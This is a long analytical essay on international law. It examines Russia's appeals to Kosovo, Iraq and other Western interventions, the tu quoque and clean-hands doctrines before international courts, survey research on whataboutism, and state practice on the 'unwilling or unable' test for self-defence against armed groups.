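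In its Kosovo opinion, the International Court of Justice considered earlier declarations of independence that the Security Council had condemned, including those of Southern Rhodesia and northern Cyprus. It explained that these were unlawful because they were "connected with the unlawful use of force" or with other grave violations, then added that the Council's practice showed no general prohibition on declaring independence. Putin quoted only this last point to parliament and left out the exception for declarations connected with unlawful force, which fits Crimea fairly well.

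Russia annexed Crimea, whereas no NATO member gained land in Kosovo. Kosovo declared itself a separate country and promised to respect its neighbours' territory, and its constitution rules out union with any other state, which in practice means Albania. Crimea's independence was only ever a step towards annexation, and this is the difference that defenders of the analogy between the two cases have most trouble explaining away.

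### Where the Western objection was weak

Even so, the charge of double standards had some merit. The United States objected in 2014 partly because the referendum violated Ukraine's constitution. Five years earlier, it had told the International Court of Justice that breaking domestic law did not make a declaration of independence unlawful internationally, and Putin was entitled to quote that statement. The objection that Russia had used force was much stronger, but the United States was badly placed to make it because it had bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation.

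The United States had also raised this problem in October 2008, when the General Assembly debated whether to ask for an opinion. Its delegate asked other members to consider what would happen if separatist movements used the Court's language to support their own claims. Russia quoted this warning in its 2009 statement and observed that the opinion might apply to similar situations elsewhere. *An Appraisal of the Legality of Unilateral Declarations of Independence*, a law journal article, says that the opinion opened a loophole that secessionists around the world now exploit, and gives Crimea as its example. The article is right about how separatists have used the opinion, but it exaggerates what the Court did, given the exception for declarations connected with unlawful force.

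Some critics go further and blame the exceptions themselves, arguing that Russia would have had nothing to abuse if Western governments had never entertained humanitarian intervention or secession as a remedy for oppression. Peters replies that these ideas are no vaguer than many accepted rules, especially in human rights law, and that governments also abuse strict sovereignty, as Syria did and as Russia did in Chechnya. A state willing to invent facts can misapply any rule. This seems to me to answer the critics only partly, because inventing persecution gains a government little unless other states think that persecution might justify secession.

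Peters regards the 1999 intervention in Kosovo as tolerable and Kosovo's 2008 secession as exceptionally justified, but admits that both were hard cases. She grants that double standards damage the rule of law and that, if either was illegal, the states responsible sound hypocritical when they accuse Russia, but that would not make Russia's conduct any less unlawful.

### The legal case for invading Iraq

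Iraq was useful to Russia in a different way. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they argued from three resolutions that the Security Council had already authorised the war. They did not ask for a new exception to the ban on force.

The Security Council authorised states in Resolution 678 of November 1990 to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait from Iraqi occupation and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire, which obliged Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, offered it a final opportunity to comply and warned of serious consequences. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, told Parliament that a material breach revived the authority to use force that the Council had granted in 1990.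 The United States made much the same argument in a letter to the Council as the invasion began.

Most of the dispute was about who could decide that the ceasefire had collapsed. Opponents of the invasion said that only the Security Council, which had set the terms, could declare them void. They pointed out that Resolution 1441 sent any further breach back to the Council, and that the American ambassador had assured members it contained no "hidden triggers". Britain and the United States answered that the text required the Council to discuss a breach, not to take another decision. But they had sought a further resolution, and dropped it when they could not get enough votes. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that were supposed to constitute the breach.

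Russia could not rely on this argument legally, because it depends on an earlier Security Council authorisation and the Council had never authorised force against Ukraine. But Russia could point out that a permanent member had invaded Iraq on a weak argument and false intelligence.

### What the citations were for

In his televised speech of 24 February 2022, as the full invasion of Ukraine began, Putin listed Western military interventions. He started with NATO's bombing of Belgrade, which the Security Council had not approved, and complained that when Russia raised it, Western officials talked about circumstances instead of law. That complaint reasonably describes Matheson's list of factors. Putin accused the West of distorting the Council's decisions on Libya and called the coalition's operations in Syria aggression, because neither the Syrian government nor the Council had agreed to them.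 He spent the most time on Iraq, which he said the United States had invaded without any legal grounds, and on the vial that Secretary of State Colin Powell had held up in the Council.

Putin did not mention these wars when he gave Russia's legal basis for invading Ukraine. In the translation published by GB News, he cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, the approval of the upper house of parliament, and treaties of friendship with the Donetsk and Luhansk republics that Russia had ratified two days earlier. He could hardly have relied on the invasion of Iraq as legal authority minutes after calling it illegal. In 2022 he listed the wars as an accusation, whereas in 2014 he had used Kosovo's independence as part of a legal defence, though a poor one.

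Putin aimed much of this at Russians. The Kyiv Post reported that millions watched the 2014 speech live on television while hundreds cheered in a Kremlin hall. He ended it by citing opinion polls in which about 95 percent of Russians said their country should defend Russians in Crimea, and 83 percent said it should do so even if that damaged relations with other states. People who already felt that strongly did not need the Court's permission, but Putin used the comparison with Kosovo to tell them that the foreigners calling Russia a lawbreaker had no standing to do so.

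Putin also gave a motive unrelated to Kosovo. He said that if Ukraine joined NATO, the alliance's ships would be based at Sevastopol and threaten the whole south of Russia. He introduced the Kosovo precedent as a reply to Western critics. This suggests that Russia used Kosovo more to justify its use of force than as a model for deciding to use it. The Crimean authorities certainly copied the form of Kosovo's secession, and they cited the International Court of Justice's opinion on it. We can't tell from Putin's speech whether Russia would have left Crimea alone without Kosovo's example, since a leader's public speech is poor evidence of why he acted.

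In 2014 Putin also appealed to Americans, Germans and Ukrainians, reminding the Germans that Moscow had supported their reunification. He thanked China for considering the historical context and India for its "reserve and objectivity". On 27 March the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and declared that the referendum had no validity, by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, including China's and India's. Twenty-four members did not vote, including Serbia, whose loss of Kosovo was the basis of Putin's argument.

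Ninety-three of the UN's 193 members therefore declined to support Ukraine, which Russia could present as a respectable result. That result is much harder to attribute to Russia's citations of Kosovo and Iraq. Governments abstain to protect trade, arms supplies or their neutrality between large powers, and a vote does not show whether a government acted for one of these reasons or out of resentment over Iraq. In March 2022, after Putin had recited a longer list of Western wars in more detail, 41 more states voted against Russia than in 2014. The invasion was also far larger and more violent than the seizure of Crimea, so the two votes are not cleanly comparable. But the states that newly voted against Russia evidently gave more weight to what it was doing in Ukraine than to what the West had done in Iraq.

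## "You did it too": tu quoque and clean hands in international law

On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin accused his critics by listing Western wars, but he did not explain what their guilt meant for Russia's. Lawyers use the term *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", for the reply that an accuser has done the same thing. *Between show-trials and Utopia* (2019), a study of its use in criminal trials, classes it as a fallacy because it attacks the accuser's hypocrisy without answering the accusation.

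A government accused of using force unlawfully might reply "you did it too" to argue that the accuser's breach excuses its own, bars the accuser from complaining, or shows that the rule no longer exists. The law rejects each of these arguments for a different reason.

### "Your breach excuses mine"

This argument came closest to succeeding at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Germany's leaders after the Second World War. Admiral Karl Dönitz had commanded the German submarine fleet, which sank merchant ships without warning. His lawyer produced evidence that the US Navy had fought much the same way in the Pacific. In its 1946 judgment, the tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but it cited American and British practice and declined to base his sentence on those breaches. He still served ten years for other crimes, including waging aggressive war.

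American conduct therefore spared Dönitz a punishment without making what he did lawful. His case also concerned how to fight at sea, not whether a state may start a war. The American military tribunals that later sat at Nuremberg addressed the question of starting a war directly. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, describes how defendants in the Ministries case pointed to the secret protocol of 1939, in which the Soviet Union accepted Germany's invasion of Poland and made clear that it meant to invade too. The defendants argued that this disqualified the Soviets from enacting the law under which they were being tried. The judges answered that a law remains effective even if one of the legislators who voted for it was guilty of the same thing. They also noted that the defendants argued only that it was unfair to prosecute them,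 never that the invasion would have been legal if the Allies had carried it out.

The tribunal in the High Command case likewise held that showing someone else committed a similar crime does not clear an accused person. Heller thinks the tribunals were right, and notes that no domestic criminal system accepts the defence, but he is uncomfortable with the result. Some of the Nazi doctors on trial were charged over experiments that they had continued after the war for the American military. That is a good reason to prosecute more people rather than to acquit the doctors.

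The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the fullest rejection of tu quoque in its January 2000 Kupreškić judgment, excerpted in the ICRC's *Charges*, part of a Red Cross casebook. Bosnian Croat soldiers had attacked the village of Ahmići in April 1993 and killed Muslim civilians in their homes. The defence suggested that the attacks were justifiable because Muslim forces were doing the same to Croats. The judges replied that the laws of war do not depend on reciprocity, and that most of them are absolute, so a soldier must obey them whatever the enemy does. Appeal judges confirmed this in later cases, which are collected in *Tu quoque* by the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's work. Evidence of the enemy's crimes can still be relevant. According to a 2019 appeal ruling in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, whether a court admits such evidence depends on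 its purpose and on whether it tends to refute a charge.

The law sometimes lets one state's breach excuse another's. A state that has suffered a breach may take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer complies. Suppose Averna's raid on Borland's chemical plant ended a month ago. Borland could freeze Averna's state assets or stop honouring an aviation agreement, even though either step would normally be unlawful. But it could not bomb an Avernan factory. Under Article 50 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures may not affect the obligation to refrain from the threat or use of force. Borland may use force only if it can show it is still defending itself.

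Countermeasures must also be aimed at the state that committed the breach. Even if the law allowed forcible ones, Russia could not have taken them against Ukraine for what NATO did to Yugoslavia.

During a war, states have traditionally had a harsher option called a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to force the enemy back into compliance. According to the ICRC extract, a reprisal must be a last resort after a warning, be ordered by leaders at the highest level, be proportionate, and stop when the enemy's violations stop. The Kupreškić judges also held that customary law now forbids all reprisals against civilians. This part of the judgment is more open to challenge, because the judges conceded that no consistent state practice supported such a rule and relied mainly on *opinio juris*, although they knew that France and Britain had kept the option open in principle. Their rejection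 of tu quoque does not depend on it, since the attackers of Ahmići were not trying to enforce the law against anyone.

### "Your breach bars you from complaining"

Under the doctrine of clean hands, a state's own wrongdoing bars it from bringing a related claim. A government that invokes the doctrine can admit that its critic's wrongs do not excuse its own and still argue that the critic has no right to bring a case. Toh (2024), in *Did the ICJ Wash its Hands out of the Controversies*, lists several Latin maxims that lawyers use for versions of the idea, such as *ex injuria jus non oritur* ("illegal acts do not create law").

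The best-known supporter of the clean hands doctrine at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) was the American judge Stephen Schwebel, who dissented in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. Schwebel believed that Nicaragua had been arming the rebels in El Salvador and had misled the Court about it. He argued that Nicaragua's claims should fail because it had provoked the acts it was complaining about. The majority did not adopt this reasoning.

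Schwebel's facts could have supported both a self-defence argument and a clean hands argument. If Nicaragua was attacking El Salvador, the United States might have had a right of collective self-defence and would not have needed the clean hands doctrine. The doctrine makes a difference only where the accuser's wrongdoing gave the accused no right to use force. It is least attractive in those cases, because a court that accepted it would leave an unlawful attack without a remedy on the ground that the victim had also done wrong.

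The Court has since rejected the plea in stages. Pakistan raised it when India sued over Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian prisoner whom Pakistan had sentenced to death as a spy. In 2019 the Court said that unclean hands could not by themselves make a case inadmissible if the Court had jurisdiction. It repeated this in March 2023, in Iran's case against the United States over Iranian assets. That left open whether a state could use the plea later in a case, as a defence to the claim itself.

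Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 2017 under two treaties, accusing it of failing to stop the financing of terrorism in eastern Ukraine and of racial discrimination in Crimea. Russia first raised clean hands against the terrorism claims in its last round of written argument, in March 2023. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024) records that the Court had always treated the doctrine "with the utmost caution" and had never upheld it or recognised it as law. The Court then held that the doctrine cannot be applied between states once jurisdiction is established and the application is admissible. Unclean hands cannot make an application inadmissible either, so states now have almost no way to use the plea before the Court.

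Kowalczewska and Pauli (2024), in *Comments on the ICJ Judgment on Application of the International Convention*, call the ruling an important precedent. Toh criticises how little reasoning the Court gave. Tuzmukhamedov, the judge Russia had chosen for the case, disagreed with the result and argued in *Separate opinion, partly concurring and partly dissenting of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* that the conditions for applying the doctrine were met under both treaties.

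A state that believes its accuser is guilty can sue it back. Russia has done this in the case that Ukraine brought over Russia's claims of genocide in the Donbas. Solomakha (2026), in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, reports that the Court admitted eight Russian counter-claims on 5 December 2025 by eleven votes to four. Further written arguments are due from Ukraine by 7 December 2026 and from Russia by 7 December 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Genocide case*. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic and Partners Publish New Brief* warns that the order lets Russia recast the proceedings as a wide-ranging attack on Ukraine, and a delay of two years or more also harms the state that sued. But Russia must still prove the counter-claims, and even if it does, that will not remove its own guilt.

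### "Your breach shows the rule no longer exists"

Many treaties work as exchanges. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend or terminate the treaty. If Averna stops honouring a trade agreement with Borland, Borland may be able to stop as well, leaving the agreement without practical effect.

The ban on force is not an exchange of this kind, because each state owes it to the international community as a whole. In its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment, the ICJ said that every state has a legal interest in seeing such obligations kept, and its first example was the outlawing of aggression. The Kupreškić judges relied on that judgment to draw the same distinction for humanitarian rules. When Borland invades its small neighbour, it therefore breaks an obligation to the neighbour and to more than 190 other states.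 Averna's earlier raid did not release Borland from its obligation to the other states.

The ban is also *jus cogens*, so Averna and Borland could not sign a treaty allowing each to attack the other. It would be odd if they could reach the same result by both breaking the rule.

A government that cites its critics' wars usually has a weaker case than Borland, because the state it attacked did not fight those wars. Russia has cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade, but Ukraine took no part in it. Even if the ban on force were only a set of bilateral bargains, NATO's breach towards Yugoslavia would not have ended the bargain between Russia and Ukraine.

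Under the usual account of custom, the rule could still lapse for everyone if enough states broke it and few objected. In *What Remains of Law Against War*, the American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell (2024) rejects this because she holds that the ban belongs to natural law, which does not depend on anyone's consent and so cannot shrink. She begins by saying that the law against war appears to be dead, and she accepts that widespread breaches can make a rule disappear on a positivist theory, which traces law to what states do and agree to.

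If she is right, no number of breaches could prove the rule is gone. But a government that does not believe in natural law has no reason to be persuaded, and one that wants to use force is unlikely to start believing in it. The reasoning in the Nicaragua judgment protects the ban less completely, but anyone can check it against what states say after each new war.

### Why the reply works outside court

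While a judge has to decide whether an act was lawful, a voter or a foreign minister has to decide whether to support the accuser, perhaps at some sacrifice, and can reasonably ask whether the accuser means what it says. American governments have taken seriously the danger that accusations of hypocrisy will lose them support. In 1985 the Reagan administration organised and paid for a conference in Washington to rebut Soviet comparisons between the American invasion of Grenada and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 2014 President Obama gave a speech in Brussels answering Russia's comparisons of Crimea with Kosovo and Iraq.

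The political scientists Chow and Levin tested whether such comparisons, commonly called "whataboutism", change Americans' minds. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 2,452 American adults online. Each person read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in dangerous conditions and planned to deport them. In both stories, the United States criticised the foreign government and promised to punish it.

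Chow and Levin randomly varied the country, which could be Russia, Turkey or Germany, and its answer. Some people read that it had made no comment, and others that it denied wrongdoing. The rest read that it had accused the United States of double standards, citing recent American conduct of the same kind, older conduct of the same kind, or something unrelated (the torture of terrorism suspects). Compared with no comment, the replies had these effects:

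| American conduct cited | Approval of the US criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | down 18 points | down 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | down 13 points | down 9 points |
| Unrelated | down 7 points | no significant change |

The researchers had expected a friendly country to be more persuasive, but Russia's reply lowered approval by 21 points and Germany's by 22. Of the possible reasons they asked about, loss of faith in the sincerity of American criticism accounted for nearly 32 percent of the fall in approval, doubt that the United States was the right country to police others for about 12 percent, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent for about 5 percent.

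In January 2022 Chow and Levin ran a second experiment with 3,200 people, in which an American spokesperson replied. In the election story, it didn't help for the spokesperson to dismiss the comparison, say that American interference promoted democracy, or admit fault and promise reform. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees reduced the damage to approval by 8 points, and admitting fault reduced it by 11.

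These are large effects for a few sentences of text, but the design favoured the accused government. Participants read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its claim about the United States, and such clear confirmation is rare in a real dispute. Neither story involved an invasion or an air strike, and people may be less forgiving of a war than of campaign money. Chow and Levin also surveyed only Americans, and they leave the publics of third countries, which matter most for a vote at the United Nations, to later research. Another survey experiment, *Strategies of Contestation*, examined how governments answer charges of breaking treaties on torture, trade and chemical weapons. It reports that the foreign policy preferences of a government's supporters limit which answers it can use.

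### Double standards and the votes on Ukraine

Many people outside the West have made the comparison. O'Connell cites an Iraqi human rights lawyer, Yanar Mohammed, who sees no legal difference between the invasion of Ukraine and thirty years of American force against Iraq. According to the Brazilian political scientist Matias Spektor, poorer countries resent the West's tone of moral superiority largely because they see the United States and its close allies as the main violators of the law against war. The complaint grew with the war in Gaza. In December 2023 the United States vetoed a Security Council draft demanding a ceasefire, casting the only vote against it. The General Assembly then backed a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, a larger majority than had condemned Russia's invasion.

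It is much harder to show that the charge changed how any government voted on Ukraine. O'Connell's sources here are mostly scholars and a former diplomat, not ministers explaining a vote. Corten and Koutroulis only suspected that the charge explained part of the fall in support for Ukraine in November 2022, and some governments may have had other objections to a resolution on reparations. Bolivia is the most suggestive case, because it brought up Western wars and abstained while still calling the invasion unlawful. If resentment influenced that vote, it made Bolivia less willing to side with the accusers but did not change its view of the law. Chow and Levin's American respondents reacted similarly, losing trust in their own government more than they came to see the two countries as morally equal.

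O'Connell thinks the damage extends beyond lost votes. She argues that since the Cold War the United States and its allies have promoted a "rules-based international order" that is separate from international law and has two tiers. Its members claim the privilege of using force with little legal justification, but hold everyone else to the Charter. In her view, this has gradually weakened the law's authority over all states, including those that complain about the double standard.

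Part of O'Connell's argument has a good reply. A government that accuses the United States of a double standard is relying on the standard, and a hypocrite who pretends to obey a rule concedes that the rule exists. Russia could not have used Iraq to embarrass Washington if nobody thought that invading Iraq was wrong. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore evidence that the ban on force is law. But O'Connell also makes a claim about behaviour, which this reply does not answer. A government can believe that the ban is law, conclude that powerful states ignore it whenever they like, and decide that it would be foolish to hold back.

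As a remedy, she proposes that influential states set out the law clearly and obey it themselves. Chow and Levin found that old misdeeds did less damage than recent ones, which gives her proposal some support, at least with an American audience.

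## How other states took up the US case for self-defence against armed groups

A government can cite another's wars in arguing against it without adopting its view of the law, as Putin did with Iraq. After 2001 some governments went further and adopted an American legal claim that a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country, even if that country's government has attacked nobody. Russia used the claim to threaten Georgia, and Canada and Australia repeated it almost word for word when they joined the air campaign in Syria. But Israel and Turkey had made much the same claim for years before the United States bombed Afghanistan, so the influence of the American example is easy to overstate.

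### The claim after 11 September 2001

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1368 within a day of the attacks of 11 September. It called the attacks a threat to international peace and security and recognised the right of self-defence. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September, repeated both points and obliged every state to cut off terrorists' money and deny them safe haven. The Council did not identify the attackers or authorise a war in either resolution.

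On 7 October the United States began bombing Afghanistan, and its ambassador, John Negroponte, reported the action to the Council under Article 51. He wrote that al-Qaeda, which Afghanistan's Taliban regime supported, had played a central role in the attacks. The United States was therefore striking both al-Qaeda's training camps and the Taliban's military installations. He added that self-defence might require "further actions with respect to other organizations and other States" (International Information Programs, 2001).

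That sentence seems to have worried other governments more than the bombing did. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told reporters that it had "caused some anxiety among the membership", according to Dawn, though the Americans had assured him that they were only keeping their options open. On Afghanistan itself, Annan pointed out that the Council had reaffirmed the right of self-defence (International Information Programs, *U.N. Secretary-General Affirms U.S. Right to Self-Defense*, 2001). The Council's members "took note" of the American and British letters (United Nations, *Press Statement on Terrorist Threats by Security Council President*, 2001). This fell short of agreement, but it was much milder than the condemnation Israel received over Osirak.

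Negroponte's argument relied partly on the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda. The State Department's legal adviser, John Bellinger, later stated a broader rule. In a 2006 speech in London, he said that a state may respond with force at least where the state harbouring its attackers is "unwilling or unable" to act against them. The word "unable" makes the rule broader because it covers a government that wants to stop the attackers but cannot.

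### The test and the objection to it

In answers to its parliament in July 2015, the Dutch government set out the conditions for using force in self-defence against an armed group. The group must have carried out an armed attack using another state's territory, and that state must be unable or unwilling to end the group's activities. The force must also be necessary and proportionate, as in any case of self-defence.

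Suppose a militia in Borland's mountains crosses the border and kills two hundred Avernan soldiers. Averna would have to show that the raid was grave enough to be an armed attack, that it came from Borland, and that Borland would not or could not deal with the militia. Another legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in 2016 that inability is clearest when a state has lost control of the area where the group operates. To show unwillingness, governments usually list the requests that the other state ignored. When the United States fired at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998, it told the Council that it had repeatedly tried to persuade both governments to stop cooperating with Osama bin Laden's organisation.

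Even if Averna shows all this, Borland has not attacked it. Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, describes the victim's problem as whether to use force on the territory of a state with which it may have no conflict. According to an article in Just Security, supporters of the test have failed to explain what happens to the host state's right not to have force used on its territory, or to its right to defend itself against the intervening state. If Borland's air force shoots down an Avernan bomber on its way to the militia's camp, it is hard to see how both sides could be acting in lawful self-defence.

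One response to this difficulty is to treat the host state as an attacker too. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) lists two versions of this among the main approaches. One attributes the group's attack to the host, and the other relies on Article 3(g) of the General Assembly's Definition of Aggression, which covers states that send armed bands abroad or are substantially involved in sending them. Neither applies to a government that is merely weak. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* (Chinkin and Kaldor, 2017) points out that the judges in the Nicaragua case did not treat even supplying weapons to rebels as an armed attack.

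In *Unable or Unwilling*, a talk to military lawyers, Ruys (2019) suggested another answer, that the host state need not have done anything wrong. Unlike countermeasures, legal pleas such as distress and necessity do not depend on an earlier breach. He therefore saw no fundamental conflict between the law of state responsibility and self-defence against a group whose host is blameless. His argument removes a logical obstacle to such a right but does not show that states have accepted it.

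There is also the practical objection that the state that wants to strike decides whether its neighbour has done enough, and it will often be judging a neighbour it dislikes. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, think supporters of the test have failed to change the law partly because they have not dealt with rule-of-law concerns about it.

### Russia's warning to Georgia

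In 2002 Chechen fighters were sheltering in the Pankisi Gorge, a valley in Georgia near the Russian border. Putin chose the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks to threaten Georgia over the fighters. Lavrov, then Russia's UN ambassador, sent Putin's statement to the UN in *Letter dated 11 September 2002* (Lavrov, 2002).

Putin spoke of enclaves outside governments' control, where the authorities were "unable or unwilling to counteract the terrorist threat". He said that people who had helped prepare the September 11 attacks had established themselves in Georgia, along with those who had blown up apartment buildings in Russia. He said Russia reserved the right to act under Article 51 if Georgia could not secure the border, kept ignoring Resolution 1373 and did not stop the raids. He asked the General Staff to report on the possibility of striking "reliably identified terrorist bases".

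Putin's argument closely matched the American case. He connected his enemy to al-Qaeda, relied on a resolution that the Council had adopted because of the attacks on the United States, and named a host state that would not or could not act. He addressed his complaint partly to "our partners in the anti-terrorist coalition". He did not cite the war in Afghanistan as a precedent, but he made the statement on the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks, which made the parallel clear.

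Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied in a letter that his ambassador circulated (Adamia 2002, *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002*). He argued that Article 51 did not apply because Georgia had not attacked Russia. He also said that most of the fighters were Russian citizens whom Russia's war in Chechnya had pushed across the border. He called Russia's reading of Resolution 1373 arbitrary and offered to let international experts, including Russians, inspect any site. His first point is the standard objection to the test, and the others question whether Russia could rely on a danger it had helped to create.

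Russia began striking Georgia before it made its legal argument. Its aircraft raided Georgian border areas five times between 29 July and 5 August, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *No Casus Belli*, and Russian spokesmen variously denied and justified the strikes. On 31 July, the foreign ministry said that Georgia was unable to restore order in the gorge and did not really want to. Putin appealed to Article 51 six weeks later. The American claim gave him a better way to explain such strikes, but that is poor evidence that he would not have ordered them without it. Still, the raids came after September 2001, so the example of Afghanistan may have encouraged him.

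Twelve years to the day after Putin's statement, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman said that American strikes on Islamic State in Syria would be "an act of aggression" without the consent of Syria's government or a Security Council decision. The following week Russia's ambassador told the Council that operations against terrorists needed either the host government's consent or a Council decision. That rule would have forbidden the strikes Putin had threatened in 2002.

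### The letters about Syria

Islamic State, also called ISIL or ISIS, held large parts of Iraq and Syria by the summer of 2014. Iraq asked other states for help, but Syria had not agreed to American strikes on its territory. The governments that attacked the group there therefore had to explain why they could do without Syria's consent. Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, collected what they said:

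| Letter to the Security Council | What it offered on the lack of Syrian consent |
|---|---|
| United States, September 2014 | Syria was "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory |
| Canada, March 2015 | The same formula |
| Turkey, July 2015 | Syria was "neither capable of nor willing" to prevent the threats |
| Australia, September 2015 | The same formula as the United States |
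| France, September 2015 | No formula; France cited Iraq's request and a direct threat to French security |
| Germany, December 2015 | Syria had lost effective control of the area that ISIL occupied |

The Canadian and Australian letters borrow most clearly from the American letter, which refers to the government "of the State where the threat is located". Both allies repeated that phrase almost word for word and followed it with "unwilling or unable".

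Germany's version is narrower because it covers only territory that a government has lost control of. It would not justify bombing a state that fully controls its territory, even if that state were "unwilling" in the American sense. Belgium adopted the German wording in June 2016 and added that the situation was exceptional. Denmark and Norway, also writing in 2016, relied on Iraq's request and on a November 2015 Security Council resolution that called on states to eradicate the group's safe haven.

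Some governments used the American formula at home but left it out of their letters to the Council. Prime Minister David Cameron told the British Parliament in November 2015 that Syria's government was "unwilling and/or unable" to stop the attacks on Iraq, but Britain did not mention the test in any of its three letters to the Council. The German government used similar words when it asked the Bundestag to approve the deployment. Perhaps both governments wanted to reassure their own legislators without committing themselves to a general rule in front of other states.

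### Strikes with a different claim, or none

Iran repeatedly invoked Article 51 to justify attacks on the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group with bases in Iraq. In 1996 it told the Council that Iraq was not in a position to control its northern territory, which is close to the "unable" half of the test. In 1999 it made a different argument, blaming Iraq for the group's attacks because it gave the group sanctuary and "unhesitating support". Chachko and Deeks found no Article 51 letter for Iran's strikes on Kurdish militants in Iraq in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In 2014 President Hassan Rouhani said the use of force in Syria was illegal without Syrian consent or a UN mandate.

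Israel has also been inconsistent about giving legal justifications. It used the full formula about Lebanon in 1981, and in 2006 it blamed Lebanon's "ineptitude and inaction" for Hezbollah's attack. But it gave no legal justification for the strikes on Hezbollah in Syria that other sources attributed to it between 2013 and 2016, or for reported attacks in Sudan on weapons bound for Gaza.

In 2004 Rwanda complained to the Security Council that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not or would not deal with Hutu militias on its territory. Rwanda was preparing a justification for operations there, but it denied that its troops had crossed the border, despite evidence from UN peacekeepers that they had.

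In February 2019 India struck a camp at Balakot in Pakistan after a suicide bombing by the group Jaish-e-Mohammad. India's foreign secretary said that Pakistan must have known about such camps, had received information on where they were and had taken "no concrete actions" against them. He justified the strike by the threat of an imminent second attack and called it "non-military preemptive action". He did not invoke the American formula, though his complaints about Pakistan could have supported it. Chachko and Deeks classify India as ambiguous. India may have had good reason to avoid a general rule, since some of its neighbours could accuse it of sheltering militants.

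Australia's prime minister, John Howard, faced the same problem in 2004, when an Indonesian television interviewer asked whether his views on striking terrorists abroad applied to Indonesia. Howard said he was "simply stating a principle" and did not expect to act on it there, because Indonesian forces would deal with any terrorist group themselves.

### Counting supporters

Chachko and Deeks list ten states that explicitly endorsed the test: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They count Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters, and class ten more entries, one of which covers a group of Arab states, as ambiguous. They list six objectors: Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico. The list dates from 2016, with additions up to 2019.

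The method favours the test because a single endorsement puts a state in the top category permanently. Russia stays there despite calling the American strikes aggression. The method also counts the Czech defence ministry as an explicit supporter, even though the ministry said it was not sure whether the criterion was part of customary law. Without those two, eight of the 193 UN members are explicit supporters. South Africa counts as an implicit supporter because of the apartheid government's raids on its neighbours in the 1970s and 1980s. But in 2000, under a democratic government, it sent the UN a declaration by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, that condemned Turkey's incursions into Iraq and rejected "hot pursuit" as an excuse.

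Chachko and Deeks also shortened the list of objectors by leaving out governments that criticised others' use of force but had already used force in similar circumstances themselves. They were open about these choices, and they aimed to collect statements rather than to decide whether customary law had changed.

Stricter readers counted far fewer supporting states. In December 2014 Deeks wrote that the "unwilling or unable" test was starting to seem "better settled as doctrine". Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (2014) replied that she had earlier admitted finding no cases in which states clearly said they followed the test out of legal obligation. Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015) objected that her main article cited only two states that officially endorsed it. By September 2015, Opinio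 Juris' *That “Broad Consensus” for Unwilling/Unable Just Got Less Broad* (2015) counted at most four supporters and listed Russia as an opponent. Part of the gap between four and ten comes from letters that governments wrote later, but much of it comes from disagreement over what counts as an endorsement.

Ruys told the military lawyers that counting "partly misses the point" because, however one classifies Germany, Belgium or Denmark, all three accepted that an armed group's attack can trigger self-defence even when no state is behind it. This suggests that the underlying idea has wider support than the American test, but it does not settle how much the host state must have failed to do before another state may bomb its territory. Brunnée and Toope conclude that a few mainly Western states have not changed the law, because support has been neither consistent nor widespread. The silence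 of most other governments would count as support for the test only if it amounted to acquiescence.

Mexico brought the disagreement back to the UN on 24 February 2021 with an informal Security Council meeting on self-defence against armed groups. The United Nations' *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (2021) says Mexico wanted to discuss "upholding the collective security system". Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) describes the debate as "all over the map". The day after the meeting, the United States bombed facilities in Syria that Iraqi militias were using. Nobody alleged that Syria controlled or even supported those militias, so the strikes raised the same question that Mexico had asked.

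### What the American claim added

Chinkin and Kaldor find it striking that powerful non-liberal states echo the liberal democracies' elastic claims of self-defence. But many of the non-liberal states' claims came before 2001, so they could not have echoed claims the democracies made after that.

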